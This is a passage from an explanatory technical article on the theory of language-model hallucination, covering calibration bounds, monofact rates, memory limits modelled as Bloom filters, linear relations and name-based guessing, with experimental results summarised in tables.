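Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound cannot be much higher, using a crude model that memorises its training data. With a monofact rate of 12%, the model repeats a known fact 88% of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement uniformly at random. It is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at most 12% of the time. Each false statement is very improbable. With a million names and 365 possible birthdays, its probability would be about one in three billion.

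### Adding questions and "I don't know"

A model that writes freely can stick to people in its training data, but when a user asks for a birthday, the user chooses the person. Kalai and colleagues therefore extended the result to prompts in 2025 and allowed "I don't know" as a valid response.

They start from a yes-or-no problem: is a given response valid? Half of the test cases are valid responses and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this problem if one accepts the responses to which it gives more than a certain probability. For birthdays, the threshold is 1/364, because every person has 364 wrong dates. The researchers prove that

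error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses ÷ possible errors) − δ

The ratio divides the largest number of valid responses to any prompt by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt. For birthdays it is 2/364, since both the right date and "I don't know" are valid. A classifier that can't distinguish right dates from wrong ones is wrong about half the time, so a model that can't distinguish them either but has to name a date is wrong nearly all the time.

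δ is a limited measure of miscalibration that compares the share of the model's own responses above the threshold with the share of real responses above it. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training keeps δ small, for much the same reason that it produces semantic calibration. If the two shares differ, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a suitable constant would lower the loss.

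They then apply this to facts without any pattern. For each prompt, one correct answer is drawn at random, and the training data contains either that answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose prompt appears exactly once with an actual answer. With N training examples and at least 99% probability, the error rate is at least

singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

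With a million examples, the third term is about 12 percentage points, enough to cancel a singleton rate of 12%. With a billion, it is half a point, so a singleton rate of 20% for birthdays implies an error rate of at least about 19% if δ is zero.

The researchers also describe an efficient algorithm that achieves δ = 0 with an error rate of almost exactly 364/365 of the singleton rate. This is the rate expected of a model that guesses evenly among 365 dates whenever it doesn't know the right one.

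Pre-training doesn't produce a model that always replies "I don't know", even though such a model would make no errors, because it would predict the training text badly. Real documents that begin to state a birthday nearly always go on to give one, and mid-sentence retractions are rare. This argument applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that one could build a system that answers from a database of questions and answers and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would also predict text poorly.

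### Would giving up calibration help?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that accepting a less calibrated model is not enough to avoid hallucination under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions. They define innovation as the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. Never innovating would prevent hallucination in this setting, because everything in the training data is true.

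The rate follows from how rare true statements are among unseen ones. A million people with one birthday each give 365 million possible statements and a million facts. Das and Srivastava prove a bound that, with these numbers, gives at least a 95% chance that falsehoods receive 94% or more of the probability the model puts on unseen statements. More training data does not weaken this bound. Their version in terms of the missing mass is very weak, because it divides the missing mass by the number of facts plus one. With a million facts, a missing mass of 12% guarantees a hallucination rate of only about one in eight million statements.

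The proof of another of their bounds covers two ways a model can hallucinate. The model can spread its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of which are false, or concentrate it on one unseen statement, which is almost certainly false too. The hallucination looks like a confident answer only in the second case.

Their small experiments used simple models, which predict each word from the few words before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. As the share of new sentences rose, so did the share that a human and four language models judged not to be reviews. This is weak evidence about invented facts, because whether a sentence could be a review differs from whether a factual statement is true.

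### Experiments with monofacts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship more directly. They turned film data into records with six fields: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They set the monofact rate of the training data by repeating some records more often than others. They trained bigram models, which choose each field based only on the previous one. Such a model can easily start a record with one film and finish it with the director of another.

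As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The increase agrees with the theory, and the hallucination rate could rise more slowly than the monofact rate without violating the bound because miscalibration rose too. By the same bound, a model trained only on monofacts that is wrong half of the time must be heavily miscalibrated.

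Miao and Kearns then deliberately increased miscalibration, while keeping the monofact rate fixed, by giving extra weight to 312 of the 5,000 training records (about 6%). This halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Giving extra weight to every record had no effect, because the changes cancelled out when the model's counts were turned back into probabilities. The researchers think the improvement came from moving probability towards facts the model had learned well and away from uncertain ones, where truths and falsehoods look alike.

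They found something similar in small transformers fine-tuned on 10,000 invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. The effect depended on the architecture. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

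Hallucination here means false statements in text that the model produces freely. The researchers measured errors on prompted questions separately. For T5-Small, those errors stayed at about the level they had reached before the repetition began, whereas ordinary training kept slowly reducing them. Extra weight on known facts can reduce false statements in free text because the model writes about those facts more often. When a user asks about an unseen person, the model cannot write about known facts instead, and the experiments did not measure its confidence in such answers.

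### Frequent errors do not require high confidence

The theory implies that calibrated base models must make errors, while the definition of a confident hallucination implies poor calibration. Both can be true because a model's error rate is different from its confidence. For example, a model might be asked a billion birthday questions, 80% about people whose birthdays it has learned and 20% about people it has never seen. The table compares three ways the model could respond to questions about the unseen people. In each case, it answers correctly about everyone else, and the training text never contains "I don't know". The last column applies the bound of Kalai and colleagues with a singleton rate of 20%.

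| Response to strangers | Top confidence | Actual error rate overall | δ | Error rate guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every date | 0.27% | 19.9% | 0 points | 18.9% |
| 90% on an arbitrary date | 90% | 19.9% | 17.9 points | 1.0% |
| Always "I don't know" | none in a date | 0% | 20 points | 0% |

The model that spreads its probability evenly across dates and the model that puts 90% on one date make errors equally often, so a model's confidence can't be inferred from its error rate.

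The bound is close to the actual error rate only for the model that spreads its probability evenly. For the confident model, δ cancels nearly all of the bound. The theorem explains why a well-calibrated base model gives wrong birthdays, and it predicts that repeated samples will give many different dates. It doesn't explain why a model would settle on one wrong date and repeat it. To do that, the model must be miscalibrated on questions about strangers. Minimising loss would tend to remove that miscalibration if such questions were common in training and the model could recognise them.

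These bounds do not explain the overconfidence in the biography experiment. Each person in the training data appeared about 32 times, so there were practically no monofacts and the missing mass was practically zero. In that case, the theorems do not imply that the model must make any errors. The bounds also cover only facts from the same source as the training text, and the held-out people could never appear in that text. Invented entities fall outside the bounds for the same reason. Kalai and Vempala treat prompts that may have no factual completion, such as a request for the names of 15 fictitious elves, as a separate cause of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also list prompts unlike the training data as an additional source of error.

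## Why a model with limited memory accepts some non-facts

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Anxin Guo and Jingwei Li, ICML 2026) shows that a model can make confident errors even when its training data contains every fact. If the model has too little memory to store the facts exactly, it reaches the lowest loss by recognising all of them and giving some false claims the same high score.

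### Membership testing and Bloom filters

Membership testing means deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set. A Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970, does this with very little memory but makes occasional errors.

A small filter might have ten bits, numbered 0 to 9 and all starting at 0. A fixed scrambling rule, called a hash function, turns any name into two of these positions. If Ada gives 1 and 4, Ben gives 4 and 7, and Cleo gives 2 and 9, then storing the three names sets bits 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 to 1. To look up a name, the filter checks the name's two positions and accepts it if both contain a 1.

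Dov gives 3 and 7. Bit 3 is 0, so Dov cannot be one of the stored names. Eve gives 2 and 7, which Cleo and Ben set to 1, so the filter accepts Eve. It gives the same response for Eve as for Ada, every time. Half of the bits are 1, so a random new name has about a 25% chance of being accepted. The filter never rejects a stored name.

### How many bits a fact needs

Guo and Li treat a language model as a membership tester for facts. They start with a universe of plausible claims, such as every combination of a name and a birthday. A random subset of these claims are facts, and the rest are non-facts. The training data contains every fact. The model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the claim is a fact. Scores on facts have the distribution μ_K, and scores on non-facts have the distribution μ_N.

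The memory budget is the mutual information between the model's parameters and the set of facts, which is the number of bits of information the parameters contain about which claims are facts. This can be far less than the storage the parameters take up.

The main theorem covers the sparse limit, in which the number of facts grows but their share of the universe shrinks towards zero. Given a limit on the average error for facts and another for non-facts, the memory required is

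bits per fact = smallest KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) that respects both limits

with logarithms to base 2. No method can use less memory in the limit, and some methods come arbitrarily close. If only one pair of distributions attains the minimum, any method that approaches the minimum must also approach that pair. The theorem can therefore predict what a memory-efficient model's errors look like, as well as how large they are.

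A simple search illustrates why KL divergence appears. The search goes through an endless numbered series of random tables, each of which accepts any given claim with probability 1/4. A table accepts three particular facts with probability 1/64, so it takes about 64 tables to find one that accepts all three. Writing down that table's number takes about six bits, or two per fact, which matches the KL divergence between always accepting and accepting a quarter of the time. Anyone who can regenerate the series needs only this number to recognise the facts, but the table also accepts about a quarter of the non-facts.

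### One high score for facts and some non-facts

Guo and Li then apply the theorem to cross-entropy loss. A fact with score x has a loss of −ln x, and a non-fact has a loss of −ln(1 − x). Let ε_K and ε_N be the limits on the average loss for facts and non-facts. If the limits are too strict to meet without any memory, there is exactly one optimal solution:

score of every fact: x* = e^(−ε_K)

fraction of non-facts with the same score: q* = ε_N ÷ [−ln(1 − x*)]

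score of all other non-facts: 0

bits per fact = log₂(1/q*)

The fraction of non-facts that get the high score, q*, therefore depends only on the number of bits of memory per fact, and each additional bit halves it. Two bits per fact give a q* of 0.25, and five bits give 1/32, or about 0.03.

The model does not give doubtful claims middling scores of their own. Suppose some non-facts had a score of 0.4 that no fact shared. That score would already separate them from the facts, so the model could lower it to 0 and reduce its loss without using more memory. Only scores that facts share can stay above zero, and the proof shows that merging those scores into one is best.

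Forgetting some of the facts is also worse. The table compares three strategies when the loss counts facts and non-facts equally.

| Strategy | Bits per fact | Scores of facts | Scores of non-facts | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Recognise half of the facts | 2 | 97% for half, 34% for the rest | 97% for 1.6%, 34% for the rest | 0.51 |
| Recognise every fact | 2 | 80% | 80% for a quarter, 0 for the rest | 0.31 |

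The score of 80% is calibrated if a test contains as many facts as non-facts. For every 100 facts the model accepts, it also accepts 25 non-facts, so 80% of the accepted claims are true. When non-facts are more common, the score is too high. If someone asks the model about all 365 possible birthdays of one person, it will give 80% to the right date and, on average, to 91 wrong ones. The wrong dates are confident hallucinations because the model's confidence is far higher than its chance of being right.

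### What a threshold can and cannot do

In the optimal solution, making the model abstain below a score threshold can't remove these errors without also rejecting every fact. Every fact and a fraction q* of non-facts have the same score, x*, so a threshold of x* or lower accepts them all and a higher one rejects everything. Abstaining on a random half of the accepted claims removes half of the false ones, but also half of the facts. A developer can use q* to predict the number of errors over many non-facts, but can't use the scores to tell which accepted claims are false.

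A model could use the same memory differently and make fewer errors at lower recall, which is the share of facts it accepts. Guo and Li prove a limit on this trade-off for any yes-or-no rule, whether it uses token probabilities or a long chain of checks. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derive a simple form of the limit. If the scores contain at most R bits of information per fact and the model accepts a share α of the facts, then in the sparse limit

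share of non-facts accepted ≥ 2^(−(R + h(α))/α)

where h(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α).

| Recall | Non-facts accepted with 2 bits per fact | With 5 bits per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | at least 25% | at least 3.1% |
| 90% | at least 15% | at least 1.5% |
| 50% | at least 1.6% | at least 0.02% |

Abstention can therefore reduce errors a great deal, but it lowers recall, and a model trained for low cross-entropy loss may not have the scores needed to balance the two well. The limit stays above zero as long as the model accepts a fixed share of the facts. Guo and Li describe this as the impossibility of a "reverse Bloom filter", which would reject some stored items but never accept one that wasn't stored.

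That impossibility applies only in the sparse limit, where the universe is infinitely larger than the set of facts. In a finite universe, exact storage takes a finite amount of memory. For a fixed list of people with evenly spread birthdays, storing each birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits.

### Experiments near the limit

To test the predicted pattern, Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Each training step presented all of these strings as facts and an equal number of new random strings as non-facts. The models had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters, or about 0.6 to 2.2 per fact.

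The measured KL divergence between a model's two score distributions was about 12% above the smallest divergence that would allow the same losses. In one run that weighted facts and non-facts equally, the measured value was 1.81 bits per fact and the minimum was 1.61, which corresponds to a q* of about 33%. When facts counted four times as much, the minimum fell to 1.31 bits and the corresponding q* rose to about 40%. Putting more pressure on the model to recall every fact therefore made it accept more non-facts.

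The shapes of the score distributions matched less closely. When facts had a low weight, the scores of both facts and non-facts spread out instead of gathering at two points, which lets a threshold remove some errors. The researchers sorted the scores into 50 bins before computing the KL divergence. Binning can only lower it, so the true gap may be larger than 12%. All the runs used the same random seed. The paper is inconsistent about how rare the facts were. It describes a universe of all 26¹⁵ strings in one place and a density of about 0.3% in another, but facts are sparse in both cases. When the researchers raised the density to 30%, the gap grew to 40–45%.

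Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pre-trained model with two billion parameters, on 10,000 facts. They used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. The facts were random 13-digit IDs in some runs and the ISBNs of real books in others. To make plausible false ISBNs, they combined a real four-digit prefix with eight random digits and a correct check digit. Across 12 runs, the measured divergence was 14–22% above the minimum. Pre-training sped up learning, but this gap was about the same for ISBNs as for random IDs.

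The small transformers stored about two bits per parameter, in line with an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li. The larger add-on stored only 0.17 bits per trainable parameter, and the smaller one 0.27. At two bits per parameter, the larger add-on would have had about 42 bits for each fact, more than the roughly 31 needed to store a random ID exactly. In one ISBN run, it stored about 3.4 bits per fact. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much memory a model uses for a given set of facts.

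### Why a large model might run short of memory

Frontier models have enormous numbers of parameters, but Guo and Li argue that only a small part of this capacity goes to random facts such as birthdays. Standard training methods discourage pure memorisation, and the model learns patterns such as grammar first because they reduce the loss on so many texts. They cite an experiment by Pan, Wang and Li (2025) with 400,000 synthetic profiles, in which a model of about 253 million parameters was only about 40% accurate on people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters wrote fluent sentences but got nearly all of these people wrong.

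That experiment shows that models store rare facts poorly. It is weaker evidence for the theory's explanation of why they invent answers, because a model that has only learned to continue profiles will write some value whether or not it is short of memory.

Xu and colleagues formalise the competition between patterns and facts by dividing the information a model retains about its training data into reusable rules, facts that no rule predicts, and a record of which examples were in the training set. When the total is fixed, retaining more of one leaves less room for the others. Rules also save memory, because a model that stores everyone's parents can derive their grandparents instead of storing them too, though the parents still take up memory.

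### How this differs from missing data

In Kalai and colleagues' analysis of patternless facts, the guaranteed errors are on prompts whose answers are missing from the training data. Das and Srivastava summarise similar bounds for calibrated models. These bounds put the hallucination rate close to the missing mass, so they do not imply that a model will hallucinate when every fact is in the training data.

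The two kinds of explanation make different predictions. If a developer adds training data until it covers every fact, the missing mass falls to zero. But if the model's memory stays the same, each fact gets fewer bits, and Guo and Li's theory predicts that the model will accept a larger share of non-facts. A larger model trained on the same text has the same missing mass but may have a lower q*.

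Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, combine both sources of error for a model that answers questions instead of judging claims. There are N questions with K equally likely answers each. The model sees the answers to M of them and stores what it has seen in B bits. They prove that

error rate ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

where δ(r) is the lowest possible error rate on seen questions with r bits per question. Suppose there are ten possible answers and the model has seen 60% of the questions. Perfect recall would take 3.3 bits per seen question. With only one bit each, the model gets at least 42% of the seen questions wrong. It also gets 90% of the unseen ones wrong, since it has to guess, so its overall error rate is at least 61%. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on invented facts, errors on the facts it had been taught rose as they added more facts without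 enlarging the add-on.

This formula assumes that the model has a list of the questions it has seen, without counting the memory needed to store it. With that list, the model could abstain on every unseen question. Guo and Li's theory includes the memory needed for the list. A model can follow advice to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people only if it can tell who is unfamiliar, and storing that information takes memory.

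### What carries over to next-token training

Guo and Li's experiments labelled some claims as false, which ordinary pre-training does not do.

The lower limits on memory still apply, because they do not depend on how a model learned its scores. If the parameters contain two bits per fact about which claims are true, any rule based on the model's scores that accepts every fact must also accept at least a quarter of the non-facts in the sparse limit. The predicted score pattern may not hold, because x* and q* come from a loss that penalises high scores on non-facts. Without that penalty, a model that scores claims separately could minimise its loss by giving every claim a score of 1, which takes no memory.

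Next-token training does penalise wrong claims about seen people. The probabilities of all possible dates after a name sum to at most 1, so raising the probability of the right date lowers the total for the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues tested this situation by training transformers to predict the last item of triples such as "Alice, father, Bob", without any labelled non-facts. They set the threshold low enough to accept every true triple and counted how many wrong endings also passed. With the numbers of training triples held constant, models accepted more wrong endings when there were more rules, and larger models accepted fewer. This fits the theory qualitatively, but the lowest-scoring fact sets the threshold, so a single poorly learned triple can raise the count. Xu and colleagues also did not measure how much information the models had stored about rules or facts. Every wrong ending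 followed a name and a relation from the training data, so the test does not cover unseen entities.

Next-token training has no comparable penalty for unseen people. Compact "retrieval" structures can store a value for each name without storing the names themselves. Looking up a stored name returns the right value, and looking up any other name returns an arbitrary one. With 365 equally likely birthdays, such a structure needs about 8.5 bits per person. Rejecting 99% of unknown names would take about 6.6 more bits per person. Next-token training rewards a model for storing the first 8.5 bits because they improve its predictions about people in the text. It offers little reward for the other 6.6 unless new people keep appearing after the model has learned to recall individuals. The comparison with language models is an inference from these storage requirements, and neither Guo and Li nor Xu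 and colleagues tested it.

The biography model had plenty of spare capacity. The attributes it learned took up less than a tenth of a bit per parameter, while small transformers can store two bits. Storing enough information to reject all but one in 1,000 unknown names would have taken only about a sixth as much memory as the attributes did. Yet the model was overconfident about held-out people, so a shortage of total capacity is unlikely to be the cause. More plausibly, training did little to reward using memory to recognise which people the model knew.

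## How names and relations supply an answer for an unknown entity

The biography model favoured particular cities and employers for people who were not in its training data. These preferences must have come from what it had learned about other people.

### Partial matches in a memory of names

The recall circuit looks up names in something like a key-value memory, which stores a vector for each name (the key) with that person's attributes (the value). The memory compares the name in the question with every key and mixes the stored values, giving more weight to those with closer keys, so the match does not have to be exact.

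Suppose a memory holds three people born in Lima, Oslo and Cairo, with the keys (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The match between a name and a key is the dot product of their vectors, and

p(city) = exp(β × match) ÷ sum of exp(β × match) over the three cities

where β controls how sharply the memory favours close matches. A stranger's name has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), so it matches the Lima key at 0.8, the Oslo key at 0.6 and the Cairo key at 0. If the stranger is equally likely to come from any of the three cities, the no-knowledge baseline is log 3, or 1.10 nats.

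| β | Confidence about a stored person | Loss on a stored person | Top confidence about the stranger | Expected loss on the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.10 | 33% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.24 | 53% | 1.29 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | 88% | 3.46 |

Raising β lowers the loss on stored people, so training favours a high value. But it also makes the memory overconfident about the stranger. At a β of 10, the memory puts 88% on Lima, though Lima has only a one-in-three chance of being right. The memory is still less confident about the stranger than about the people it stores, as in the biography experiment. It isn't overconfident about a stranger whose name matches all three keys equally, because it then gives each city 33%, whatever β is.

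In these terms, Zucchet and colleagues' crowding conjecture is that adding names to a fixed-size memory moves the keys closer together, so an unknown name more closely resembles a stored one.

A rough calculation suggests that crowding would increase slowly as names are added. If keys point in random directions in 64 dimensions, the best match for a new name typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.31 among 128 stored names, 0.45 among 8,192 and 0.56 among a million. As names accumulate, more keys also match nearly as well as the best one. If many keys match about equally well and belong to people from different cities, their contributions average out towards the base rates. The conjecture therefore holds only if a few close matches outweigh the rest.

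People share parts of their names, so real names are not random vectors. The biography data used 900 first names, 900 middle names and 1,000 surnames. With 64,000 people in the training data, a held-out person shares a surname with about 64 of them, but has only about a one-in-five chance of sharing two of the three names with any of them. Zucchet and colleagues list as an open question which people in the training data influence the answer about a held-out person, and what measure of similarity determines that influence.

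### Relations that one linear map approximates

A model may also be able to produce an answer without matching the name to anyone in particular. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, start from earlier evidence that, for some relations, a single formula roughly converts the model's internal vector for an entity, s, into its vector for the answer, o:

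predicted answer vector = W s + b

The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every entity, so the formula has an output for any name, including an invented one. For a made-up star, the output may lie among the vectors for constellations, which would give the model a plausible constellation to name.

To measure how linear a relation is, Lu and colleagues took real facts, such as stars and their constellations, and read s from a middle layer of the model and o from a late one. They fitted W and b on 75% of the facts and tested the formula on the rest. Their score is the average of

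cos(predicted answer vector, o) − cos(s, o)

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The score is high if the formula brings the entity's vector much closer to the right answer's direction. In their examples, a company's CEO scores 0.62, a person's father 0.69, a star's constellation 0.92 and a landmark's country 0.94.

They then built SyntHal, a test of 3,000 questions about invented entities, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. When asked for the constellation of "Bolo-03459", for example, a model answered "Scorpius". A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible real matches for only five questions. A second language model labelled each reply as a refusal or a hallucination, counting any specific guess as a hallucination even if the reply hedged. Its labels matched human labels on all 200 randomly selected replies.

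In all four models, relations that were more linear tended to have higher hallucination rates. The table gives the correlation between linearity and hallucination rate across the 15 relations, and the average hallucination rate under three prompts. The correlations are from the first prompt, an instruction to answer with a single short phrase.

| Model | Correlation | "Single short phrase" | No system prompt | Told to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know |
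|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 64% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 21% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 48% | 27% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 87% | 27% | 0% |

The correlation was 0.90 in a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in one with 123 billion, so it does not disappear in larger models. The estimates are imprecise because they cover only 15 relations, and the 95% interval for Gemma runs from 0.19 to 0.95.

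The prompt had a larger effect than the relation. Qwen2.5 invented an answer 87% of the time, but never did so when told to admit ignorance. A relation can make an answer easy to produce, but the model can still withhold it. The zero rates also suggest that the models had some usable signal that the names were unfamiliar, although a model that refused every question would score zero too.

Lu and colleagues say that they have not shown causation, which would require changing the model's internal vectors and observing its answers. The number of possible answers could plausibly explain the link between linearity and hallucination instead. There are only a few continents, so a landmark's continent is both easy to fit with a formula and easy to guess. The researchers measured the spread of answers with the effective number of answers, the exponential of the entropy. Together with average differences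 between the models, this measure explained 61% of the variation in hallucination rates. Adding linearity raised that to 65%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Linearity remained significant with each of five other controls for the spread of answers.

SyntHal also records only whether a model answers, not the probability it assigns to that answer. "Scorpius" could have been one of many guesses with similar probabilities, so the results measure willingness to answer rather than confident hallucination in the strict sense.

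On questions about real entities, 81% of the models' 13,960 wrong answers were still of the right kind, such as a real country when the question asked for a country. This share was higher for more linear relations, and so was the share of all answers that were correct. The structure that may help a model invent answers may therefore also help it learn true ones.

### What a name suggests

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where she was born, or it may have guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* to argue that a correct answer doesn't prove the model recalled the fact.

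The researchers collected confident guesses from GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models by asking about people with computer-generated names. They counted a guess as confident if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the question. Some guesses were based on the name, such as South Korea for "Kye Ji-Su", and others on the wording, such as London after "was born in" regardless of the person. The researchers found thousands of these cases for each model, but the counts do not show how common they are because the researchers searched for them deliberately.

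These guesses also differ from recalled facts inside the model. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the name cut the probability of recalled facts by about 80% but had little effect on the confident guesses as a group. That group includes both guesses based on the name and guesses based on wording, and the name shouldn't matter for the latter. Restoring the middle layers' state at the end of a corrupted name brought back recalled facts, but no single position was decisive for the guesses.

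In their surname experiment, Wang, Dong and colleagues varied the strength of such a pattern through ρ, the probability that a surname determines an attribute. As ρ rose, the models' answers about unseen people increasingly followed the surname rule. This effect and the drop in detector performance also appeared when the researchers continued training SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, on the biographies mixed with ordinary web text.

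Detectors based on confidence can lose accuracy as ρ rises, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an attribute has 100 equally common values. When ρ is 0, a calibrated model has 1% confidence in its best guess about an unknown person, compared with nearly 100% for a remembered fact. When ρ is 0.9, its confidence in the guess is about 90%. The gap shrinks from about 99 percentage points to 10, and ordinary variation in confidence can hide much of what remains.

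Wang, Dong and colleagues also tried refusal training, in which a model learns to reply "I don't know" to questions about unseen people. They tested it on 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown ones whose names came from the same distribution. As ρ rose, the models became worse at telling the two groups apart. They refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Almost all of the lost accuracy came from refusing questions about known people rather than inventing answers about them.

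One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that a strong surname rule leaves the model less to learn about individuals during pre-training. The model would then store less about each person, and refusal training would have less to use as a sign of familiarity.

Larger models did no better, across sizes from about 100 million to one billion parameters. But even the smallest had far more capacity than 10,000 biographies require, and increasing a model's size gives it no incentive to ignore a surname that predicts the attribute. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about frontier models, which are much larger and learn from far more varied text.

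### A theorem about similarity

Wang, Dong and colleagues support their results with a theorem about kernel regression, a method that predicts the label of a new point from the labels of similar training points. Kernel regression resembles the key-value memory above but is simple enough to analyse exactly.

In their setup, each point on a sphere has a label of +1 or −1. In one region, which represents informative surnames, the location predicts the label 99% of the time. In another, the two labels are equally likely at each point, so a model can only memorise them. The magnitude of the model's output is its confidence, and a detector flags an answer as a hallucination if that confidence falls below a threshold.

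The theorem concerns models that fit every training label exactly and still predict new labels well. With enough data, the size of such a model's output for an unseen point is about 0.98 in the informative region and close to 0 in the coin-toss region. Any fixed threshold below 0.98 therefore accepts unseen points in the informative region. A model can avoid this by treating only near-identical points as similar. Its output is then 0 for almost every unseen point, which makes these points easy to detect, but the model has learned nothing it can apply to new cases.

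The argument shows that a model cannot both use a pattern and have low confidence wherever the pattern applies, but not that the confidence is misplaced. If a label is +1 with probability 99% and −1 with probability 1%, its average is 0.98, so an output of 0.98 is exactly right. The theorem also does not cover thresholds between 0.98 and 1. Such a threshold could in principle separate training points from unseen points, because the model's output for training points has an absolute value of exactly 1.

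### Associations in real models

Wang, Dong and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models by giving SimpleQA to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models. They estimated how strongly each question was associated with the model's answer by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's entities and the answer's by the number that mention either.

A model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer is 0.079, about eight times its overlap with the correct one.

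Models stated higher confidence and repeated the same answer more often when the association was stronger, but this would also happen if strongly associated answers were right more often. The stronger evidence comes from the two smaller models, where detectors became steadily worse at separating right from wrong answers as the association grew. In the most strongly associated fifth of questions, most detectors did barely better than chance.

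Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated wrong answers by how much they depended on the entity. They asked Llama-3-8B 12,293 questions built from Wikidata, then blocked attention to the entity's name and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. They called an error associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated if it was smaller. An example of an associated error is saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he later lived. An error is unassociated when, for example, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston answers that she was born in Portland.

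| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share of answers about the least popular entities | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers about the most popular entities | 14% | 34% |
| AUROC of answer probability against correct answers | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Refusals after training on that kind of error | 33% | 82% |

Answer probability was therefore useless for finding associated errors but fairly good at finding unassociated ones, where the model spread its probability over many answers. This difference follows partly from the definition of unassociated errors, because a prediction that hardly depends on the name will often stay close to the base rates.

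In the popularity figures, nearly all the errors about obscure entities were uncertain, which suggests that a real model often has little confidence when it guesses about people it barely knows. The confident, hard-to-detect errors were concentrated among well-known entities. But every entity in this test has a Wikidata entry, so the result applies better to rare names than to unseen ones. An unseen person with an informative name could still get a confident answer.

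### A warranted guess is not knowledge

If a surname predicts a birthplace 90% of the time, a guess about a stranger made with 90% confidence is calibrated, so it is not a confident hallucination. But it is not knowledge about the person, because the model would give the same answer for anyone with that surname, including someone who does not exist. Replacing a known person's middle name is a good way to tell a recalled fact from a guess, since the recalled fact should lose support while a guess based on the surname should stay the same. The distinction matters to users, who may read a bare "Moscow" as a recorded fact when the evidence supports only "probably Moscow, judging by the surname".

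Wang, Dong and colleagues do not separate warranted guesses from overconfident ones when they score detectors on their trained models. Their test set pairs 2,000 people from the training data with 2,000 altered versions of them, and they label each one by whether it was in the training data, not by whether the model's answer is right. A detector therefore loses points if it correctly treats a guess with a 90% chance of being right as reliable.

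To calculate the size of this effect, suppose the altered people are real, their attributes follow the surname rule, and the model is right about 99% of the people it has seen. The table shows how well a perfect detector of wrong answers would identify unseen people, and how well a perfect detector of unseen people would identify wrong answers.

| ρ | Correct answers about unseen people | AUROC of the perfect error detector at finding unseen people | AUROC of the perfect unseen-person detector at finding errors |
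|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.55 | 0.72 |

When names are uninformative, recognising unseen people and recognising wrong answers are nearly the same task. But when ρ is 0.9, a detector that flags every wrong answer and nothing else would score little better than chance on the researchers' test. The fall in detectors' scores therefore shows that they fail to recognise unseen people, but not that they fail to recognise wrong answers. The refusal rates have the same limitation, because a well-founded guess counts as a failure to refuse. The lost accuracy on known people is a harm under either definition. The SimpleQA results avoid the problem because the researchers graded those answers against the truth.

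Whether a guess is warranted also depends on whom users ask about. If they ask mainly about emigrants, and the surname rule holds for only 60% of them, the same guess made with 90% confidence is 30 points too confident. Even when the rule holds for 90% of people, one answer in ten is wrong, and the model gives those answers the same confidence as the others. Identifying the wrong answers requires information about each person beyond the surname.

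## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change

The biography model had only pre-training, but the chatbots people use have had further training. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Both can change how a model responds to a question about someone absent from its training data.

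### Fine-tuning on new people

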